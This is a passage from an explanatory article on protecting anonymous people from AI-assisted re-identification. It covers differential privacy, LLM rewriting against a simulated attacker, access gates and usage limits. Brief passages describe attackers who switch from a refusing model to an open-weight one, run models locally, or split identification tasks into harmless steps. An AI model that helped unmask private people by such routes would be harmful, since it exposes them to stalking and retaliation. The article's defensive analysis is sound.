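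Some open-weight models rarely refuse. On the MultiPriv tasks that required reasoning about a person, Qwen3-VL refused about 1% of the time and answered correctly 87% of the time. If GPT-5 refused a request, the searcher could switch to Qwen3-VL in minutes. Krčo and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 as the attacker in their own research because GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes.

Companies still have some control over the tools an agent uses. It usually needs a search engine, whose provider could notice thousands of automated queries. But three open-weight models in AgentDoxx identified 15–28% of the 822 people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. Many of these people have public careers, and a model is much less likely to have learned about the nurse. If someone runs such a model on their own computer, no company receives a request it could refuse.

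## Protection that limits what can be inferred

When a stranger can run an open-weight model at home, the nurse's best protection is to give the stranger less information to draw inferences from. Inference-based protection tries to do this by having publishers estimate what readers could infer from a statistic or a text before releasing it, and change or withhold it if readers could infer too much. The methods range from a mathematical guarantee to programs that rewrite a text until a simulated attacker fails.

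### A guarantee for statistics

Suppose the nurse's hospital publishes each month how many of its staff have diabetes. The figure goes from 41 to 42 in the month the nurse joins, and nobody else joins or leaves. Any colleague who follows the figures now knows that the nurse has diabetes. If the hospital added a little random noise to each figure, the two might be 40 and 43, or 42 and 41, and the colleague could conclude very little.

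*Differential privacy* specifies how much noise is enough. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give a definition that Dwork developed with Frank McSherry. Let K be the method that turns data into a published result, and let D₁ and D₂ be two data sets that are the same except that one of them contains an extra person's record. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

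Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Whatever the hospital publishes must therefore be almost as likely without the nurse's record as with it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two likelihoods must be, and a smaller ε requires them to be closer. For a simple count, the hospital can meet the standard by adding random noise that averages 1/ε people in either direction.

Ted explains the guarantee in terms of betting odds. After someone sees the result, the odds that the nurse's record is in the data are at most e^ε times what they were before. If a colleague thinks there is a 1% chance that the nurse has diabetes, the odds are 1 to 99. With ε = 1, they can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, or a chance of about 2.7%. This limit holds even if the colleague knows the diagnosis of everyone else at the hospital.

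When the hospital gives several answers, their values of ε add up. Ten answers with ε = 1 give a total of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the colleague's estimate could rise from 1% to 99.6%. Ten real answers might reveal far less, but the guarantee no longer rules out this worst case. To keep the total at 1, the hospital would have to use ε = 0.1 for each answer, which would raise the average error in each count from one person to ten. An error of ten would make a count of 42 nearly useless, though it would hardly matter in a national census.

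Even so, differential privacy offers more protection than checking each answer separately. In the example of the clinic's rota, combining two facts revealed everything about the office worker, although neither fact revealed anything alone. Differential privacy prevents this because it limits what each answer can reveal, whatever the reader already knows, including all the earlier answers.

Someone still has to choose ε, and *Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023) proposes working backwards from the disclosure risk an agency will accept. For example, if the hospital wants a 1% suspicion to rise no higher than 5%, it can set ε at about 1.65. But a colleague who has noticed the glucose tablets might start at 20%, and the same ε would let that suspicion rise to 57%. The guarantee holds for any attacker, but choosing a sensible ε means guessing what attackers already suspect.

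NIST finalised guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025 and reports that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used the technique successfully. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, warns that small groups stand out and may need more noise, and that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

### From statistics to AI models

Developers can apply the same standard when they train a model. They limit how far any one document can change the model and add noise to each change, so that the finished model depends very little on that document. This could help people whom the models in AgentDoxx named from memory. However, a guarantee that covers one document at a time is weaker for anyone who appears in several. Dwork and Naor put the limit for c records together at e^(εc). With ε = 1 per document, ten concert programmes that name the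 nurse bring the factor back to 22,000.

Training a model with differential privacy also doesn't change what an agent finds on the orchestra's website. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a result, but an agent searching for one person succeeds only if that person's data changes the result. Suppose an agent names the nurse in 90% of its attempts. To satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1, it would also have to name the nurse in at least 33% of attempts if every page about the nurse disappeared from the web, when it would have no basis for choosing that name. Nobody could add the noise that differential privacy requires, because the orchestra's exact programmes are already public.

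### Why no useful release prevents every inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a simpler goal, that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved that, in general, no useful database can achieve this.

In their example, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who hears that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out Gross's height. The remark reveals little by itself, and the average reveals nothing about Gross in particular. The inference works even if Gross isn't in the database.

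The proof constructs a similar remark for almost any release. Suppose the secret is whether the nurse has diabetes, and the hospital is about to publish whether its average waiting time is over four hours. Readers think both results are equally likely. Someone tells them that the nurse has diabetes if and only if the average wait is over four hours. They learn nothing about the nurse from this remark until the hospital publishes, when they can work out the diagnosis. In general, the proof encrypts the secret with a key made from what readers will learn from the release. Noise doesn't prevent this as long as readers still learn something close to the truth, and Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself".

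Anyone is unlikely to hear a remark that matches a hospital's waiting times so neatly. Dwork and Naor accept that their attacker is arguably contrived, and they don't want people to give up on limiting disclosure. Their theorem shows that a workable standard must be weaker than Dalenius's. Differential privacy compares the result with what it would have been without the person's record, so it doesn't protect Gross's height. Limiting what readers can learn from all their information combined requires assumptions about those readers.

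A realistic test therefore has to specify which facts count as secret, what the attacker already knows or can look up, how capable the attacker's tools are, and how much time and money the attacker will spend. An expert who certifies a hospital's file under HIPAA makes assumptions about much the same things. These assumptions can be wrong from the start, and they also go out of date. In 2022, an expert could reasonably have assumed that no stranger would spend days comparing one anonymous interview with the scientific literature. In Li's experiment, an AI model made such a comparison in about four minutes.

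### Rewriting text until an attacker fails

Language models can also serve as the attacker in such a test. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses one to find clues that masking software overlooks. In one example, someone wrote of walking over to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment contains no place name for masking software to remove, but the phrase refers to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer was probably living there.

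Their method works in rounds:

1. One model reads the text and tries to infer eight attributes of the writer, such as age, location and occupation.
2. A second model receives these guesses and rewrites the passages that gave the attributes away.
3. The first model tries again, using only the new version.
4. The rounds end when the first model can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number.

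The researchers tried this on the comments of 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 inferred the attributes correctly 86.7% of the time from the original comments and 66.3% of the time after Microsoft's Azure service had masked them. Its accuracy was 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% after five. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got the user's country right 46% of the time but got the city, which narrows the search far more, right only 1.3% of the time.

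Rewriting also did less damage than masking. In a study with 50 participants, people would have accepted 93% of the rewritten texts as replacements for the originals, compared with 37% of the masked ones. Each round cost less than four cents per comment. Without the attacker's guesses, the second model protected people less after five rounds than it did with them after two.

These results call for caution because GPT-4 both wrote the best rewrites and judged whether they worked. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable attacker, or one with extra background knowledge, might still succeed. The method is also closer to a category rule than it looks. The first model searches for evidence of eight listed attributes, so the nurse's blog could be vague about all eight and still mention the viola.

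Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to remove this dependence on a fixed list. Their system, AURA, first uses a model with web search to look beyond the eight attributes for other details in a particular interview that might identify the speaker, and adds them to the list. It then uses Staab and colleagues' rounds to find the risky passages. It writes several possible replacements for those passages only, favours the ones that reveal least, and breaks ties by choosing the one that loses less information.

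The test used 53 of Anthropic's published interviews for which the researchers had already found a likely identity. Three models with web search tried to identify the people again from the rewritten versions. To measure how useful the rewritten versions remained, the researchers paired facts about the speakers' backgrounds with points from their interviews and had a model check how many of the 4,758 pairs readers could still recover.

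| Method | People identified out of 53, lowest and highest of three attackers | Pairs still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the eight attributes only | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA with added details | 0–6 | 72.0% |
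| Noise on each word, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Noise on each word, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

GPT-4.1 rewrote the interviews in both AURA rows. Adding each interview's own identifying details to the list cut total identifications from 32 to 10 out of 159 attempts, with hardly any more information lost. This is the best evidence so far that searching for what identifies a particular person works better than relying on a list written in advance.

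The last two rows show what happens when a program applies differential privacy to text one word at a time. With ε = 10, nobody could identify the speakers or learn anything from the interviews. The protection came from ruining the text, not from the formal guarantee, which is weaker than ε = 10 suggests. The values of ε add up across words, so a text of 1,000 words could have a total of 10,000.

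AURA has no formal guarantee. Its results varied between attackers: when an open-weight model did the rewriting, one attacker identified seven people and each of the other two identified two. The researchers warn that such protection is difficult to future-proof. Nobody can withdraw a transcript once others have copied it, so a rewrite that works against the models of 2026 may also have to withstand those of 2030.

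Losing a quarter of the information may be acceptable for a research archive. It would be harder for the nurse to accept, because changing the ferry to "my commute" and the viola to "a hobby" might leave readers little to enjoy. The nurse also can't rewrite the concert programmes or the newspaper article, which other people published.

### Measuring one's own exposure

People could better decide what to change if they knew what their public traces reveal. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, September 2026) describes a tool for this purpose that runs on an ordinary laptop. The analysis uses no large language model, so people don't have to send their posts to an AI company to find out how revealing they are. The tool shows the passages behind each conclusion and labels guesses as guesses.

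Al Ameen argues that the usual way of measuring exposure mixes up revealing posts with lucky guesses. In simplified notation, the share of private facts that a reader gets right is

accuracy = L × R + G

where L is the share of facts that the public record supports, R is the share of those that the reader gets right, and G is the share of all facts that the reader guesses correctly without support. Suppose someone's posts reveal 10% of the facts, and a model finds 80% of these and guesses another 40% correctly. It would score 48%, but only 8 points of that would be due to the posts.

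Guesses can account for most of the score. Al Ameen asked 97 questions about each of 16 invented people, and the most common answer among the other 15 people was correct 53% of the time. A defence can't prevent correct guesses like these, so a test that counts them makes every defence look worse than it is.

In Al Ameen's tests on invented companies, the tool hid facts by replacing revealing statements with vaguer true ones, such as "senior governance" for "board of directors". This hid virtually all of 188 facts from four language models and changed 40% fewer characters than deletion did. But each fact appeared in only one place, which made the task easy. When two records about an invented person stated the same fact, deleting one did not hide it, and the nurse's overlapping clues pose the same problem.

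Hiding a pattern was harder still. The tool deleted about 1% of people's activity records to stop a program from working out when they woke up and went to sleep. That program's correct answers fell from 21 to 13 out of 32, but those of a second program, which used a different calculation, fell only from 16 to 15. Adding false searches at odd hours reduced the first program's score to 11 and raised the second's to 18. A defence planned against one attacker can therefore fail against another, or help it. AURA held up better against different attackers, perhaps because language models rely on similar clues.

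Such a tool may also report little risk only because it missed facts in the text. Articles about the invented companies stated 363 facts in ordinary prose, and the tool found 106 of them. The best of the four language models found 254 and cited passages that supported them. A defender who keeps the analysis private by running it on a laptop can therefore miss facts that an attacker could find with a more capable model.

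### Judging whether information fits its setting

Some disclosures are fine even though people can learn a lot from them. *Contextual integrity*, the principle in OpenAI's revised Spec, comes from Helen Nissenbaum, who defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit its setting. The theory describes each flow by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, or the terms on which it is shared. For example, when a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, the doctor may share that information with a specialist for treatment but not with the patient's employer.

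The orchestra gives concertgoers the nurse's name to credit the performance. An agent that gives the same name to a reader of the nurse's anonymous blog reveals a different type of information, who writes the blog, to someone the nurse never agreed to tell. The theory can explain why the connection between the name and the blog is private, which a list of data types can't do.

But contextual integrity depends on an accepted norm. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Conductor* that it doesn't settle what that norm should be. People may disagree, for example, about whether readers should be able to find out who writes a blog that accuses a hospital of neglect. Contextual integrity also doesn't predict what people can infer, so a checker that looks at each flow of information separately would find nothing wrong with telling a music lover the names of viola players.

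Researchers have begun to train models on people's judgements of what is appropriate. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 assessments from 599 people, who compared messages drafted by AI agents and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed. During training, the model that scored new messages was given people's assessments of earlier drafts for the same task. Small open-weight agents trained this way matched people's judgements better and scored better on existing privacy tests.

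Two people who assessed the same message agreed about 78% of the time on whether it leaked private information. This is better than chance, but a model trained on one person's judgement will often be wrong by another's. The disagreement is understandable, since a friend's new job may be a secret or already well known, depending on the friends.

Existing models are also unreliable judges. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), their judgements diverge further from people's as situations become richer, and change with how a scenario is presented. Even a model that judges well may not act accordingly. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) cites research on the gap between what models judge appropriate and what they do as agents. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs and must share some information and withhold the rest to succeed.

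Most of this research examines whether an agent keeps information confidential when it handles someone's emails or files. Much less of it examines whether an agent would identify a stranger from public pages. Training on re-identification would need examples in which every source is public and only the connection between them is private.

### Controlling what an agent collects

An organisation can restrict which documents a model receives instead of trusting the model's judgement. Thornton and colleagues put a fixed program, which they call a gate, between a model and a clinic's records. Each document is labelled with its sensitivity level and the job roles that may see it. The gate has a list of which staff look after which patients. It passes a document to the model only if the person asking has the right role and, for records about a patient, looks after that patient. The gate ignores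 the wording of the request, so nobody can get extra documents by telling a persuasive story.

In a test with 105 invented documents and 24 people, the gate followed its policy in all 2,520 combinations. However, wrong labels could still lead to wrong decisions. When language models wrote the labels instead of people, they got the sensitivity right for 78–86% of documents, but one model got the list of permitted roles right for only 23%. Labelling the same documents five times with the same instructions changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the model.

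The researchers also tested models on 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA. The most accurate model setup was right 87.8% of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. A model can score high accuracy despite such failures because the other 194 disclosures were lawful. A program that allowed everything would have been right 90.7% of the time.

A gate of this kind protects a clinic well from staff who ask for more than they should see. It doesn't estimate what someone could infer or account for earlier requests, so it would release two permitted documents even if together they revealed a secret. It also requires someone with the authority to label every document, and nobody has that authority for the public web.

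A developer could have a second model read a web-searching agent's notes after each search and estimate whether they were narrowing towards one private person. In the nurse's case, this check might let the agent find the hospital and the orchestras, then stop it when the viola section narrowed the list to seven names. No published experiment seems to have measured how well this works against re-identification. The check would face the same difficulties as a purpose rule, because someone looking for a viola teacher also ends up with a short list of names. It would also have to act before the agent displayed or stored the pages, since in AgentDoxx a person's name often appeared in the search results of models that declined to give it.

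One experiment gives some indication of how much checking the finished answer can help. Suleymanov and colleagues had one model look for sensitive content in an answer and another rewrite it, for up to a fixed number of rounds. Across 13 models, the share of answers with such content fell from 78% to 51%, and the answers' usefulness score fell by about 10%. Most of the improvement came from a cautious instruction given before the first draft, which had already reduced the share to 55%. As with their test of safety classifiers, the figures are only a rough guide to privacy. Letting the models reason for longer made the first drafts riskier, because the models made deeper inferences, but it also made the rewriting safer.

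### Limits on a conversation or an account

A company can apply the same checks to everything a user has asked. Within one conversation, it could run a simulated attacker on the whole exchange before each answer, as AURA does on an interview, and withhold any answer that would make identification likely. This would require at least one extra model call for every answer that needed checking.

Account-wide limits are most useful against people who search in bulk. Suppose a company allowed each account 20 searches a day for the identity of an anonymous writer. A government trying to identify the writers behind 10,000 forum accounts would need 500 days with one account, or ten days with 50. Opening 50 accounts isn't hard, but it costs money and creates a pattern the company could notice. The limit wouldn't prevent a single search for the nurse.

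To enforce such limits, the company has to recognise these searches and record who made them. The record would include searches by a woman checking whether a violent former partner has moved nearby, and by a journalist verifying a source. It could also expose the users, as Ko and colleagues' experiment with AOL's search histories showed. A company that kept long histories to prevent re-identification would be storing similar data, linked to account names.

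The company could reduce this danger by keeping only a daily count for each account and deleting the questions themselves. But it could then no longer tell whether several innocent questions concern the same person, and a patient user could evade the count by asking one question a day. To judge more precisely what its users can infer, a company has to know more about them.

Differential privacy avoids this conflict in statistical databases because the total ε is counted for the dataset as a whole. The hospital adds up what it has revealed to everyone, so it doesn't need to know who asked. When it reaches the limit, it stops answering everyone. A chatbot can't cut off access to a ferry timetable in this way, since passengers will keep needing it.

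### How the protections compare

The table separates the main forms of inference-based protection because they suit different situations and fail for different reasons.

| Protection | What it blocks | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | Requests for listed data, such as home addresses and card numbers | Names and everyday details that identify someone when combined | Wrongly withheld details, such as a researcher's public email address |
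| Purpose rule | Open requests to identify someone, if the model obeys | Tasks split into harmless steps, invented purposes, and models that users run themselves | Refusals to historians, students and others with good reasons to ask |
| Inference-based: differential privacy | Conclusions that depend on one person's record in a statistic or a training set | Exact details that are already public, and inferences from general facts | Noise, especially in small groups, and a limited number of answers |
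| Inference-based: rewriting against a simulated attacker | Most identifications by attackers similar to the simulated one | Better attackers, later models, and pages that other people control | About a quarter of the useful information in AURA's test, plus computing time |
| Inference-based: checks on an agent's searches or a user's history | Searches that visibly narrow to one private person, and searches in bulk | Anything the user learned elsewhere or asked from another account | Wrongly stopped searches, extra computation, and records of what users ask |
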